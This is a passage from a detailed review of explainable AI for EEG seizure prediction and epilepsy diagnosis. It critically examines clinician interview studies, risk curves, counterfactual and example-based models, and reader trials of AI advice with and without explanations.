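The models differ in how easily a person can follow the calculation. A logistic regression is the easiest to follow. A vote among 15 support vector machines, classifiers that each draw a boundary between preictal and interictal windows, is harder. A vote among three convolutional networks that take the EEG directly as input is the hardest to follow.

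| Model | Mean sensitivity | False alarms per hour | Patients above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13% | 0.40 | 5 of 40 |
| Support vector machines | 17% | 0.87 | 7 of 40 |
| Convolutional networks | 4% | 0.18 | 3 of 40 |

These are poor results. If the test for each patient used the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 40 would pass by luck, and three or more would pass about a third of the time, so the networks' three successes are hardly evidence that they predicted anything. Luck is a less likely explanation for the other two models, since it would produce five or more successes about 5% of the time and seven or more about 0.3% of the time.

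### What the interviewees saw

The researchers chose ten cases to explain, ranging from patients for whom the model had predicted every seizure to patients for whom it had never raised an alarm. The slides showed the features and electrodes each model used, with SHAP scores and, for the logistic regression, the weights. A curve over the whole recording showed the model's "Firing Power", the share of recent windows it had labelled preictal. The model raised an alarm when this share reached 0.7. The plot also marked when the patient was asleep.

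For moments of interest, mostly false alarms and missed seizures, the researchers added counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. For the networks, they also used LIME to mark the parts of the EEG that led to a preictal label.

The researchers first showed the explanations to ten data scientists and revised them in response. They then showed the new version to ten clinicians from an epilepsy centre, all neurologists or EEG technicians. They asked open-ended questions and analysed the transcripts with grounded theory. In this method, researchers label passages of text, group the labels into themes and build a theory from the themes, instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. They stop interviewing when further interviews bring up nothing new.

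Interviews are a good way to discover what clinicians object to, but they can't measure how common an objection is or whether an explanation improves decisions. The study had no prediction-only arm and did not measure trust, confidence or accuracy.

No clinician raised a problem with the transparency of the support vector machines or the networks, but this silence is especially hard to interpret. Pinto and colleagues treat it as proof that interpretable models may not lead to more convincing explanations. But even if the ten clinicians had been a random sample, zero objections would be compatible with about a quarter of all clinicians objecting. The interviews also mostly used different patients to explain different models, so the clinicians had little chance to compare a transparent and an opaque explanation of the same alarm.

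### Curves of risk over time

After the interviews, Pinto and colleagues called the Firing Power curves the most intuitive explanations, largely because they prompted questions. In patient 8902, the curve for the logistic regression rose no higher than 0.40 during the day before one seizure. It then climbed steadily to 1.0 in the preictal period, crossing the alarm threshold too early. This counted as a false alarm, but all the interviewees accepted the researchers' explanation that the brain had probably begun its transition a little sooner than the training labels assumed.

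The explanation may be right, but the curve is weak evidence for it. Firing Power is a moving average over a window as long as the assumed preictal period. If that period is 30 minutes and every label switches from interictal to preictal at once, the curve still climbs gradually, reaching 0.7 after 21 minutes and 1.0 after 30. A slow climb therefore doesn't show that the brain changed slowly. Any false alarm that happens to come shortly before a seizure could also be excused this way.

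A clinician could also easily misread the scale, especially as the paper describes Firing Power as a probability of seizure occurrence. Based on the study's averages, the logistic regression would have predicted about 14 of the 104 seizures and raised more than 400 false alarms in roughly 1,400 hours of testing. Only about three in 100 alarms would have come before a seizure, even though Firing Power was at least 0.7 at every alarm.

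Clinicians struggle to interpret even genuine probabilities. *Seizure forecasting* cites a study in which obstetricians mostly misinterpreted the estimated risk of Down syndrome after a screening test. The paper found no evidence on how to share seizure-risk estimates with clinicians or how clinicians should respond to them, and says many probably won't want to receive every warning.

The curves did suggest patterns over time that attribution scores for a single window could not. In patient 93402, false alarms clustered between midnight and 6 a.m., around midday and around 6 p.m., and both test seizures fell in the night-time cluster. The researchers suggested that the alarms marked periods when a seizure was more likely but did not always follow. One clinician thought the risk was rising from day to day because the hospital was reducing the patient's medication.

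The discussions also revealed a disagreement about what "preictal" means. Clinicians often think of the preictal period as a sudden event that begins seconds before a seizure, whereas the models were based on the assumption of a slow change lasting 30 to 60 minutes. When the researchers showed that the 15 support vector machines largely agreed, the data scientists were reassured, but the clinicians tended not to answer because they doubted the definitions. Their caution was reasonable, since models trained on the same three seizures and labels can all make the same mistake.

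### No known pattern to compare with

*Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Automatic Seizure Detection* (2019) shows how a clinician can check the explanation of a detected seizure. In one seizure that began in a single part of the brain, the highest scores were mostly at electrodes over the right temporal lobe, which matched a clinician's description of the seizure. If the highest scores had been on the left, the clinician would have had reason to doubt the explanation or the model.

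Clinicians can't recognise preictal patterns by eye, so a highlighted segment can't confirm to them that an alarm is justified, even if it accurately shows what the model used. A deletion test can show that the model depended on the segment, but researchers need data from more seizures to learn whether the activity in it tends to precede them.

This would explain why the clinicians found no pattern in the segments that LIME marked. The researchers also asked whether the electrodes showed signs of synchronising, but the clinicians saw none. According to Pinto, LIME often marked some points in the EEG but not similar ones a few seconds later, and he concluded that the network did not follow a neurologist's reasoning. LIME's random sampling could produce the same inconsistency, so repeating the analysis on the same windows would have been a useful check.

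Clinicians can still recognise signals that should not trigger an alarm, such as those from chewing or a loose electrode. An explanation can therefore more easily give them a reason to reject a prediction than to accept one.

The interviewees found a model more trustworthy when it used electrodes near the area where the patient's seizures start. However, the use of distant electrodes could also be explained, since seizures may arise from networks that span both hemispheres. Pinto and colleagues could not draw a conclusion from the electrodes' location without more data.

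One objection is that the models were too weak for the interviews to show anything about explanations. If a network has learned nothing about coming seizures, clinicians will find no precursor in its explanations, even if precursors exist and a better network could find them. Pinto and colleagues concede that the models perform far below the level needed for clinical use. They reply that they deliberately included good and bad cases because explaining only successes would give an incomplete picture. They add that an explanation can sometimes justify a failure and preserve some trust in the model.

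The reply is convincing for the general discussions of features, curves and false alarms, because clinicians will have to deal with models that fail. It is not convincing for the LIME result. The three networks had some success in only one of the three patients, patient 8902, in whom they predicted one of two seizures without a false alarm. They made no correct predictions in the other two. Repeating the interviews with a model that had predicted dozens of seizures in the same person would be a much better test of whether clinicians can recognise what it uses. The researchers recommend recording patients for months while they live at home.

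### The gamma features of patient 8902

Pinto and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of explaining a seizure predictor is to improve it. An explanation suggests a hypothesis about the patient or the model, which the researchers then try to refute. If the model passes their tests, they trust it more; otherwise, they revise their assumptions and start again. The thesis relates this to Karl Popper's view that science advances when scientists try to prove their theories wrong.

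Their main example is patient 8902, for whom the logistic regression predicted both test seizures with 0.11 false alarms an hour. Five of its seven features involved gamma activity at an electrode over the left temporal lobe. The clinicians were suspicious because scalp electrodes pick up little of the brain's gamma activity and a lot of muscle activity. One said, "until proven otherwise, everything is an artefact." The researchers hypothesised that the patient's muscles jerked before seizures and that the model had detected the jerks.

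The researchers had no video of the patient, so they retrained the model separately on the power in each frequency band, the total power and the signal's variance. Before the first test seizure, all the versions distinguished the preictal period about equally well. Before the second, most of the curves had a similar shape, but the delta, theta and total-power models would have raised more false alarms, while the gamma and alpha models would have raised none. Muscle activity typically appears in the beta and gamma bands. Since slower bands showed much the same change, the researchers rejected the muscle hypothesis in favour of a general change in the EEG before seizures.

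The test is inconclusive because models trained on delta, total power or variance could all respond to the same muscle activity. The paper's methods describe band power as relative, meaning each band's share of the total, so extra muscle activity in the gamma band lowers every other band's share. If delta supplies 60 of 100 units of power and muscle adds 50 units of gamma, delta's share falls from 60% to 40%, total power rises by half and variance rises too. A jerk can also move the electrodes, which adds slow waves to the recording.

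Sleep is another possible cause. Pinto notes in the thesis that EEG contains more muscle activity when a person is awake, so the gamma features might just separate waking from sleep. Falling asleep or waking up changes all the frequency bands, which matches the results from the retrained models.

In a master's thesis from the same research group, *On the clinical acceptance of EEG seizure prediction methodologies*, Batista (2022) repeated the exercise with 31 support vector machines. For patient 8902, the new model used only gamma-related features and again predicted both seizures. Without those features it performed worse, though still above chance. Batista thinks this eases some of the suspicion, but names video or electrodes inside the skull as the best way to check for muscle activity.

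The model for another patient, 94402, raised fewer false alarms without the gamma features, and Batista suggests that muscle activity had caused some of the earlier ones. However, the best preictal period for the new model was 50 minutes instead of 10. A longer preictal period makes the system stay silent for longer after each alarm, so this change alone could have reduced the count.

The predictor for patient 8902 could still be useful even if video showed jerks, because jerks that reliably came 20 minutes before a seizure would be a good warning sign. Its usefulness would then depend on whether the alarm also sounds when the patient moves for other reasons. The clinicians suggested checking how the models behaved while patients ate, got up or scratched their heads. This would test the suspicion more directly than comparing retrained models on the same two test seizures.

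### Testing the time of day

The clinicians also asked whether the models did better in patients whose seizures tended to come at the same time of day. Pinto and colleagues compared the logistic regression EEG models with a "clock", which ignored the EEG and gave a warning from 30 minutes before to 30 minutes after the time of day of each training seizure. The EEG models predicted 29% of seizures, with an average of 1 hour 32 minutes under warning. The clock predicted 15%, with 2 hours 52 minutes under warning. In six patients, the EEG model was better on both measures.

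Batista's comparison was less favourable to the EEG. Her support vector machines predicted 34% of seizures, but their warnings lasted almost 11 hours. The clock did better on both measures in four patients and the EEG model in three, and neither count was statistically significant. Her table never lists more than three hours of warning for the clock, even for test recordings that lasted several days, so it seems to compare one day of the clock's warnings with a whole recording of the model's. The earlier study gives the same average for the clock, so both comparisons may understate the value of the EEG.

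Other hypotheses came from looking through all 40 patients' curves. In 21 patients, the logistic regression performed poorly before at least one seizure, and the patient had fallen asleep or woken up during the preictal period. Pinto and colleagues report that this count is statistically significant. Batista, who used a similar test, assumed a 5% chance of such a coincidence for any one seizure. People with epilepsy can wake several times a night, so the real chance may well be higher. Measuring it in seizure-free periods would have been safer than assuming it.

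### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactuals sound more like everyday explanations than a list of scores does. Suppose the alarm in the two-channel example sounds when the score exceeds 1. With 2 on the left and 1 on the right, the score is 2, so the alarm sounds. It would not have sounded if the left had been 1, if the right had been 0, or if both sides had been half a unit lower. All three statements are true, but a clinician who saw only one of the first two could easily conclude that only that side mattered.

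Pinto and colleagues looked for the smallest change in each feature that would alter the prediction. One slide listed changes at a left temporal electrode that would have removed a peak in the risk curve: more beta power, a lower ratio of theta to high gamma, and less high gamma. These features can't change independently. Lowering high gamma alone would raise the ratio, but the slide listed a lower one.

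The researchers concluded that the counterfactuals were not relevant, mainly because patients can't change their brain activity, such as their gamma power, at will. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, can try to earn more after learning that a higher income would have changed the decision. The researchers suggested that counterfactuals might help in forecasting if the model included factors patients can influence, such as sleep, meals and medication. Even then, the model would have to capture cause and effect. If patients tend to sleep badly because a seizure is approaching, sleeping longer might lower the predicted risk without preventing the seizure.

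Later work has tried to make counterfactuals more realistic. *COunterfactual Reasoning for Temporal EXplanations* (Zannotti, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) introduced CORTEX, a method for explaining seizure detectors. CORTEX represents the EEG as a network of connections that changes over time. It searches past examples for one that leads to a different output, rather than inventing an altered recording. It filters the candidates by how much their structure differs from the current recording, how far apart they are in time and how robust they are.

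On clinical seizure data, CORTEX scored 3.73 times as high as earlier methods on validity and 6.32 times as high on fidelity. Validity usually means how often a counterfactual changes the model's output. CORTEX's implausibility score was zero, which is less surprising given that it retrieves real recordings, and these should rarely be unrealistic.

A retrieved example could be useful in detection, where a neurologist can compare two real traces and see that only one contains a seizure. In prediction, both traces might look ordinary to her, and they would differ in many ways unrelated to the alarm. The abstract mentions no evaluation by clinicians.

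### Later interviews

Later interview studies have asked clinicians about related technology but have not established whether explanations help them assess a seizure prediction. In *A qualitative study exploring physician perspectives*, Seth, Xie and colleagues (2025) interviewed physicians who treat epilepsy in Malaysia about a proposed service that would predict seizures from heart signals. The physicians were interested, particularly in support for clinical decisions and an objective record of seizures. They also worried about extra work, somewhat distrusted the technology and expected some patients to find it hard to use. The concern about workload also applies to explanations, since they take time to read.

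Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025) interviewed 20 neurologists, neurosurgeons and psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland for *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*. Closed-loop devices read brain signals and adjust electrical stimulation automatically, for example to stop a seizure or reduce a tremor. Nine of the clinicians saw little value in technical details such as the type of algorithm. Eleven raised concerns about the output, including its safety and benefit to patients, and several wanted to know whether the training data included patients like their own.

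Only three clinicians asked, without being prompted, for tools such as feature rankings or counterfactuals. That figure probably understates interest in them, since clinicians may not ask for tools they have never used. The interviews also covered many conditions besides epilepsy and did not test explanations of actual alarms. Still, they support the impression from Pinto's interviews that clinicians care less about how a model works internally than engineers often assume.

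Many of the clinicians trusted a system more when its recommendations agreed with their own reasoning or "gut feeling". Agreement is a risky basis for trust even in diagnosis, where a system is most useful when it corrects the clinician. Clinicians can hardly use it to judge a prediction half an hour ahead, because looking at the EEG gives them little basis for a feeling either way.

One interviewee described a case in which medical knowledge exposed a bad explanation. A data scientist was delighted by a hormone level that a model had relied on, but the clinician recognised it as a stand-in for a drug given only to very sick patients. Schopp and colleagues point out that brain signals are harder to judge, because clinicians often can't interpret the input itself, let alone how the model uses it. The interviewees could suspect muscle activity in the gamma features of patient 8902, but unlike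 the clinician in the hormone case, they didn't have the knowledge to confirm it.

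## Studies of explanations in epilepsy diagnosis

Pinto's interviews collected opinions about explained predictions. A few other studies have measured what people do or prefer when an AI system explains its output, though for diagnosis rather than seizure prediction. There is less evidence than some reviews suggest. Ahmad and colleagues write in their January 2026 survey that saliency maps and layer-wise relevance propagation let clinicians see which parts of an EEG influenced a decision, "improving diagnostic confidence", but neither of the two works they cite for this measured anyone's confidence in a diagnosis.

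*Aggregating Intrinsic Information to Enhance BCI Performance through Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes networks trained on EEG from 214 people in nine datasets to tell whether a person was imagining moving their left or right hand. The study was about federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without pooling their recordings. The researchers averaged saliency maps over time and drew them as head maps for 20 of the people. In the dataset that gained most from the shared training, the maps highlighted electrodes over the motor cortex, as expected, while a network trained on that dataset alone relied more on a frontal electrode. The maps helped the researchers interpret their model, but the study did not involve diagnosis, and no clinician used the maps.

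In the second, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Tjoa and Guan (2019) come close to the opposite conclusion. They complain that machine learning papers often assume a method is interpretable without testing it on people, and they hope their survey will make clinicians more cautious. They write that layer-wise relevance propagation rests on a heuristic and needs stronger evidence than a visual check of where the highlights fall.

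Tjoa and Guan also describe the kind of test they would prefer. In their example, people get 40% right on a hard classification task without explanations. Others get 50% right with explanations from one algorithm and 80% with explanations from a second, so the second algorithm counts as more interpretable. This test is much better than inspecting maps, but if the explanations reveal each algorithm's answer and the second algorithm is more accurate, people could reach 80% by copying it. The two epilepsy studies that measured accuracy have a similar weakness.

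### Faster checking and higher trust

*XAI4EEG* (Raab, Theissler and Spiliopoulou, 2023) is the study closest to the review's claim. Its system detects seizures with two deep learning models and explains each with SHAP. It arranges the features' contributions by frequency band, electrode location and time, roughly as a neurologist reads an EEG, instead of showing them as a list of bars.

Participants assessed the system's outputs under time limits, which imitated the pressure of clinical work. They needed substantially less time to validate predictions with the new display than with selected standard SHAP plots. Interpretability, trust and confidence were also higher. The abstract refers to the participants as "users" and doesn't give their number or profession. Their profession matters because a neurologist can judge whether a highlighted rhythm looks like a seizure, while a layperson can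 mostly judge whether the picture is easy to read.

Both conditions used SHAP, so the comparison is evidence about how to display the scores but can't show whether people do better with SHAP than without it. The finding is still useful to designers because a list of several hundred bars is hard to read in a hurry.

Speed and trust can both rise while accuracy falls. For example, a reviewer who accepts every output after a glance works quickly but catches no errors. The abstract doesn't include the number of wrong outputs users caught with each display, the figure that would matter most to a hospital.

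### Readers with and without AI

Two studies did measure accuracy. The better known is *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Intensive care patients often have rhythmic or periodic EEG patterns that resemble seizures without clearly being seizures. The continuum in the title is the hypothesis that these patterns and seizures lie along a spectrum. The researchers' model, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts recordings into six classes: seizure, four of these patterns, and "other". It classifies each recording by comparing it with stored examples, called prototypes, so it can show the clinician an earlier EEG that it treats as similar.

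Eight people completed the study, none of them EEG experts. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, such as dermatology. They classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with AI and once without. In the AI session they saw one prototype next to the sample, along with a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes. Their average accuracy was 47% without AI and 71% with it, while guessing would give about 17%. They took 25 seconds per sample without AI and 32 with it.

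The preprint *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) reports that each of the eight readers improved, by between 11 and 39 percentage points. The order of the sessions could have affected these results, because practice helps whichever session comes second.

| Order of sessions | Readers | Without AI | With AI | Gain in points |
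|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI first | 5 | 46% | 73% | 27 |
| With AI first | 3 | 49% | 69% | 20 |

Practice would have reduced the gain of the three readers who started with AI, and they still improved by 20 points. If the eight readers resemble a random sample of similar staff, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain runs from about 16 to 32 points. The help from the AI was therefore very probably real, even with so few readers. (Five of the 13 people invited did not finish both sessions.)

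There is less evidence that the readers learned anything. All seven who answered a survey felt better at identifying the patterns after the session with AI, and only three did after the session without it. But the three readers who had used the AI first scored 49% without it two weeks later, hardly better than the 46% scored by readers who had not yet used it. Three readers are too few to rule out some learning, but their scores do not show the improvement that readers felt.

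The samples were also easier than ordinary intensive care recordings. The researchers chose ones on which the experts largely agreed and spread them evenly over the six classes. In the whole dataset, two experts gave the same label only 52% of the time. Nurses and junior doctors most need help with ambiguous recordings, and the study can't show how large the gain would be for those.

The other accuracy study used written notes instead of EEG signals. In *EpiScreen*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained large language models to distinguish epilepsy from psychogenic non-epileptic seizures, which look similar but need different treatment. The standard way to tell them apart is prolonged video-EEG monitoring. In the United States this commonly costs more than $15,000, and patients typically wait 8 to 12 weeks for it.

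Two residents (doctors in specialist training) agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases, and two senior neurologists did the same. In the assisted condition, they saw the model's diagnosis and integrated-gradients scores for the sentences in the notes. The table combines error counts the researchers report with counts calculated from the accuracies.

| Group | Accuracy | Epilepsy missed | Epilepsy diagnosed wrongly |
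|---|---|---|---|
| Residents alone | 79.3% | 36 | 26 |
| Residents with AI | 88.0% | 14 | 22 |
| Senior neurologists alone | 81.7% | 18 | 37 |
| Senior neurologists with AI | 89.3% | 13 | 19 |

About 77% of the patients in the source dataset had epilepsy, so diagnosing epilepsy in every case would have been right about 77% of the time. The unaided doctors did only slightly better. Roughly 70 of the 300 patients had psychogenic seizures, and the senior neurologists misdiagnosed 37 of them with epilepsy when working alone and 19 when using the AI. The improvement is worthwhile because a wrong diagnosis of epilepsy can lead to years of unnecessary medication.

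The model alone was right in 81.0% of cases. With its help, the doctors did better than either they or the model did alone, so they can't have achieved this just by copying its answers. Barnett and colleagues, however, don't report how ProtoPMed-EEG performed alone on their 100 samples, so copying could explain much of their result.

EpiScreen's evidence is weaker in other ways. EpiScreen reports its largest gain as an absolute 10.9%, but that is the relative increase. The gains were 8.7 and 7.6 percentage points. The paper doesn't state whether the doctors read the cases without AI first, or how long they waited between readings. If the assisted reading came second, some of the gain may have come from seeing the notes twice. Each pair of doctors decided by consensus, so the study has in effect two readers. Its statistical tests account for variation between cases but not between doctors.

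### The missing prediction-only arm

Both studies compared people working alone with people who saw a prediction and an explanation together. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a study also needs a group that sees the same prediction without the explanation. Trials in other specialties have included such a group, but EpiScreen doesn't describe one, and the ProtoPMed-EEG preprint doesn't mention one in its main text or appendices.

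The published result for ProtoPMed-EEG is compatible with very different effects of the example EEG. These are invented figures for the missing arm:

| Alone | Prediction only | Prediction and example | Effect of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 60% | 71% | +11 points |
| 47% | 71% | 71% | none |
| 47% | 76% | 71% | −5 points |

The result in the last row could occur if a poorly matched example led readers to reject a correct prediction. The result in the middle row could occur if readers just used the bar chart. Suppose the model classifies 80 of the 100 samples correctly. A reader who copies the model's answers on 73 randomly chosen samples and judges the other 27 with her usual accuracy of 47% would score 71% without looking at any examples.

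The readers' comments are weak evidence that the probabilities caused much of the change in their answers. One reader wrote that the probabilities were useful, and another that the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". Readers spent an additional seven seconds per sample, which suggests that they studied the extra material but doesn't show which part of it changed their answers. Agreement between readers rose from 47% to 62% with AI, as one would also expect if they were following the same bar chart, whether or not the chart was right.

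In the EpiScreen study, an unexpected prediction could have helped the senior neurologists even without an explanation, by prompting them to reread the note. If they and the model made their errors independently, they would have agreed on the correct diagnosis in about 199 cases, agreed on the wrong one in about 10 and disagreed in about 91. To reach their assisted total of 268 correct diagnoses, the neurologists would have had to resolve about three quarters of the disagreements correctly. Either the highlighted sentences or rereading the note may have helped them do this.

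The explanation is more likely to be useful for notes than for an EEG, because a doctor can read a highlighted sentence and judge it. The notes averaged about 1,200 words, so a decisive detail is easy to miss. In one patient's note, the highest-scoring sentence described redness on the left side of the face, a fluttering left eye and movements of the left arm, the kind of one-sided event that suggests epilepsy. But the ten highest-scoring sentences also included one about fluent language with intact repetition and comprehension, which seems to have little bearing on the diagnosis.

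Zhou and colleagues could separate these effects by adding two conditions, one showing only the diagnosis and one showing only the highlighted sentences. If the sentences alone produced most of the gain, the model would be useful mainly as a search tool. Doctors could then benefit from it without seeing a diagnosis that might sway them.

Adding a prediction-only arm would require more readers than these studies had. The gains of Barnett's eight readers had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. If the effect of the example varied as much between readers, a study would need about ten readers for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, and about 80 for the same chance of detecting a 3-point effect. Recruiting 80 clinicians to read 100 EEGs several times is expensive, which may partly explain why such studies are scarce.

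### How example-based models work

Barnett's team deliberately chose an interpretable model instead of adding SHAP or Grad-CAM to a black box. ProtoPMed-EEG first converts a 50-second recording into 1,275 numbers with a neural network. It then compares these numbers with those of 45 prototypes, all real recordings from the training data. Each of the six classes has five prototypes, and each of the 15 possible pairs of classes has one that lies between the two. Apart from a constant scale factor, the score for class c is:

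score(c) = Σⱼ cos θⱼ · wⱼc

θⱼ is the angle between the new recording's numbers and those of prototype j, so the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The weight wⱼc sets how strongly prototype j counts for or against class c. In one published screenshot, the model detects periodic discharges on one side of the brain. The first prototype has a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430, so it adds 0.392 to the score. The next two add 0.334 and 0.417. A clinician can check this arithmetic and look at all three prototype recordings.

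Similarity by angle ignores overall size. Applied directly to the two-channel example, it would perfectly match the window with 2 on the left and 1 on the right to a past window with 0.4 and 0.2, although the first has a risk score of 2 and the second has 0. The 1,275 numbers may well encode amplitude in some other way, but a clinician cannot tell whether they do.

*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this with ProtoEEG-kNN, a model for detecting epileptiform discharges in one-second recordings with 37 channels. The model compares recordings using the numbers its network produces and each channel's range, variance and frequency content. It gives more weight to channels that appear to contain a discharge, and displays these weights on a head map. To find these channels, it runs an older detector on each channel with all the others set to zero.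 These inputs are as artificial as the ones SHAP and LIME create, but the model uses the resulting weights in its calculation.

ProtoEEG-kNN compares each new recording with the 12,411 in its training data rather than with a fixed set of prototypes. It finds the ten most similar recordings and averages their labels. Each label is the share of eight experts who saw a discharge. If five of the ten recordings have a label of 1, three have 0.75 and two have 0.5, the model's output is 0.825. The experts disagreed on four in five recordings in the whole dataset, so an output that reflects their disagreement represents their judgments better than a plain yes or no.

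### Do the examples look similar to an expert?

An example EEG is of little use if the clinician can't see how it resembles the patient's recording. Tang and colleagues tested this with four neurologists, who had 2 to 16 years of experience, and one doctor in advanced EEG training. For each of 100 recordings, the five experts ranked four candidate matches by similarity, without knowing where each came from. Three came from different models, and the fourth was a random recording with the same label.

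| Source of the match | Ranked first | Plackett–Luce weight |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% | 0.462 |
| Deep kNN | 37.0% | 0.333 |
| Random, same label | 10.4% | 0.128 |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 5.2% | 0.078 |

The Plackett–Luce weights use the full rankings to estimate the probability that each source supplies the best match. They also imply that ProtoEEG-kNN would rank above Deep kNN, a similar method without the specialised comparison, in 58% of cases (0.462 / (0.462 + 0.333)), and above a random recording in 78%.

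The blind ranking is a sound way to compare retrieval methods, and ProtoEEG-kNN retrieves recordings that experts find similar. But the experts made no diagnoses, so the study can't show whether the examples would improve diagnosis. Tang and colleagues write that experts prefer their explanations to existing approaches, although the experts compared them only with examples found by other methods, not with saliency maps or SHAP scores.

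At least six of the eight experts had seen a discharge in every recording to be matched. This excludes the cases in which an example could do harm. If the model mistakes a harmless sharp wave for a discharge, it will tend to retrieve real discharges that look like that wave, and the closer the resemblance, the more convincing the error. A study of diagnosis would need to include such cases and count how often the example led a clinician to the wrong answer.

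The most surprising result is in the last row. EEG-ProtoPNet is an interpretable model of the same family as ProtoPMed-EEG, and Tang and colleagues trained it as a step towards their own model. It detected discharges with 80.2% accuracy, almost as well as ProtoEEG-kNN with 81.2%, but the experts would prefer a random recording to its matches about 62% of the time. Its small set of learned prototypes probably couldn't cover the variety of discharges. An interpretable model can therefore be accurate and show exactly which example it used, even when an expert can't see what the two recordings have in common.

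### Interpretable models or post-hoc scores

Barnett and colleagues argue for interpretable models mainly on the grounds that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's reasoning and often contradict one another. A prototype model's output is a weighted sum of similarities, so there is no need for a deletion test to check whether the displayed similarity affected the output.

Tang and colleagues also argue that a doctor who disagrees with a black box can only overrule it or give in. If a model shows its examples, she may find that the supposed match is, say, an eye blink, which gives her a specific reason to reject the prediction. This is plausible, and it is how doctors discuss difficult cases with each other. The study of eight readers could have tested this by checking whether they rejected wrong predictions more often when the example was a poor match.

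Interpretability also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. ProtoPMed-EEG had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black-box network that supplied its initial weights. The researchers call the difference significant, but when they repeatedly resampled the patients, the interpretable model scored higher in only 77% of the samples. Its advantage may also come from longer input, since it uses 50 seconds of signal and SPaRCNet was designed for 10. Even a tie would mean that a hospital could choose the interpretable model without losing accuracy.

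The argument's most serious limit is that, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, only the final steps of the model are interpretable. A clinician therefore has to infer how much features such as amplitude or the spacing of discharges contributed to the similarity between two recordings. If both recordings contain similar discharges and the same mains hum, the network may have matched them by the hum, while the clinician sees the discharges and is reassured. The explanation would describe the weighted sum accurately but still hide the reason for the match. Finding that reason would require applying a post-hoc method to the underlying network, with all the problems such methods have.

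Clinicians also see only part of the calculation. ProtoPMed-EEG adds up contributions from 45 prototypes, but its full interface shows three of them, and the readers in the study saw one. The "perfect fidelity" described in the preprint applies to the complete sum. A single prototype can mislead if several less similar ones together decided the class.

For seizure prediction, showing similar examples has the same problem as highlighting segments, because a clinician who can't recognise preictal activity in one recording won't recognise it in a second. But a model like ProtoEEG-kNN could also report what happened after each similar recording, which attribution scores can't do. A clinician could weigh a statement such as "Seven of the ten most similar periods in this patient's recordings came before a seizure" without reading the traces. The model would have to count separate seizures, because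 ten neighbouring windows from the same hour are one case. It would also need interictal data in realistic proportions, since a collection that is half preictal would make almost any moment look dangerous.

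## Trials of AI advice with and without explanations in other specialties

The two epilepsy studies that measured accuracy had no prediction-only arm, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Researchers in other specialties have shown clinicians AI advice both with and without an explanation, and some assigned the clinicians at random. Skin disease is a common subject for these studies because a clinician can judge a single photograph quickly and a biopsy can often confirm the diagnosis.

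### Skin diagnoses by 153 physicians

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave primary care physicians AI advice in four forms. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The detailed figures come from the preprint, whose main results agree with that article and with Zewe's (2026) account of the published version, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

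Each of the 153 physicians looked at 12 photographs and entered their top three diagnoses for each. A neural network also suggested a diagnosis, which the physicians saw in one of four randomly assigned displays:

- **Prediction alone:** the suggested diagnosis and the network's confidence in it.
- **Heat map:** the same, plus a Grad-CAM map of the photograph.
- **Similar images:** the same, plus three pictures of the suggested disease.
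- **Written reasons:** the same, plus a short explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

Without AI, the physicians' first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and one of their three choices was correct 16.1% of the time. With AI, first-choice accuracy rose by an average of 21.5 percentage points and three-choice accuracy by 43.5 points. The table gives the gains for each display, adjusted for traits such as age and experience. The last two columns compare each display's change in first-choice accuracy with the change in the prediction-only arm.

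| Display | Gain, first choice | Gain, top three | Correct advice, vs prediction alone | Wrong advice, vs prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 25.8 | 45.0 | – | – |
| Heat map | 21.6 | 48.8 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Similar images | 21.0 | 43.8 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Written reasons | 17.7 | 36.9 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

Physicians' first choices improved most with the prediction alone, the result Zewe highlights, but their top three choices improved most with the heat map. None of the differences between displays was statistically significant. The 153 physicians were spread over four displays and two orders of presentation, so each gain was measured in only about 20 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the written reasons runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. The trial therefore gives no evidence that any explanation improved first choices, but it doesn't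 show that explanations made them worse.

The physicians made surprisingly little use of the advice. A physician who always copied the network would have been right on about 80% of the images. With AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 33% of the time, and their top three choices included the right answer about 60% of the time. They often seem to have added the network's suggestion to their list without putting it first. In this trial, physicians lost far more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice.

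Their caution would have made more sense in practice, because the researchers had selected images to reach the 80%. The network's balanced accuracy on the four main diseases in its own test data was 48%.

Confidence rose by 1.8 points with the prediction alone, 2.4 with similar images, 2.8 with the heat map and 3.5 with the written reasons. The written reasons had the largest gain in confidence but the smallest gain in accuracy, although these differences between displays could also be due to chance.

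One result favours the written reasons. Among physicians who saw them, those who were more confident tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 among physicians working without AI. An explanation that helps doctors know when they are likely to be right could be valuable even if it doesn't raise their average accuracy.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

When the network was wrong, no display changed the physicians' accuracy by more than about 2 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. The lead author told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, but for others it may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

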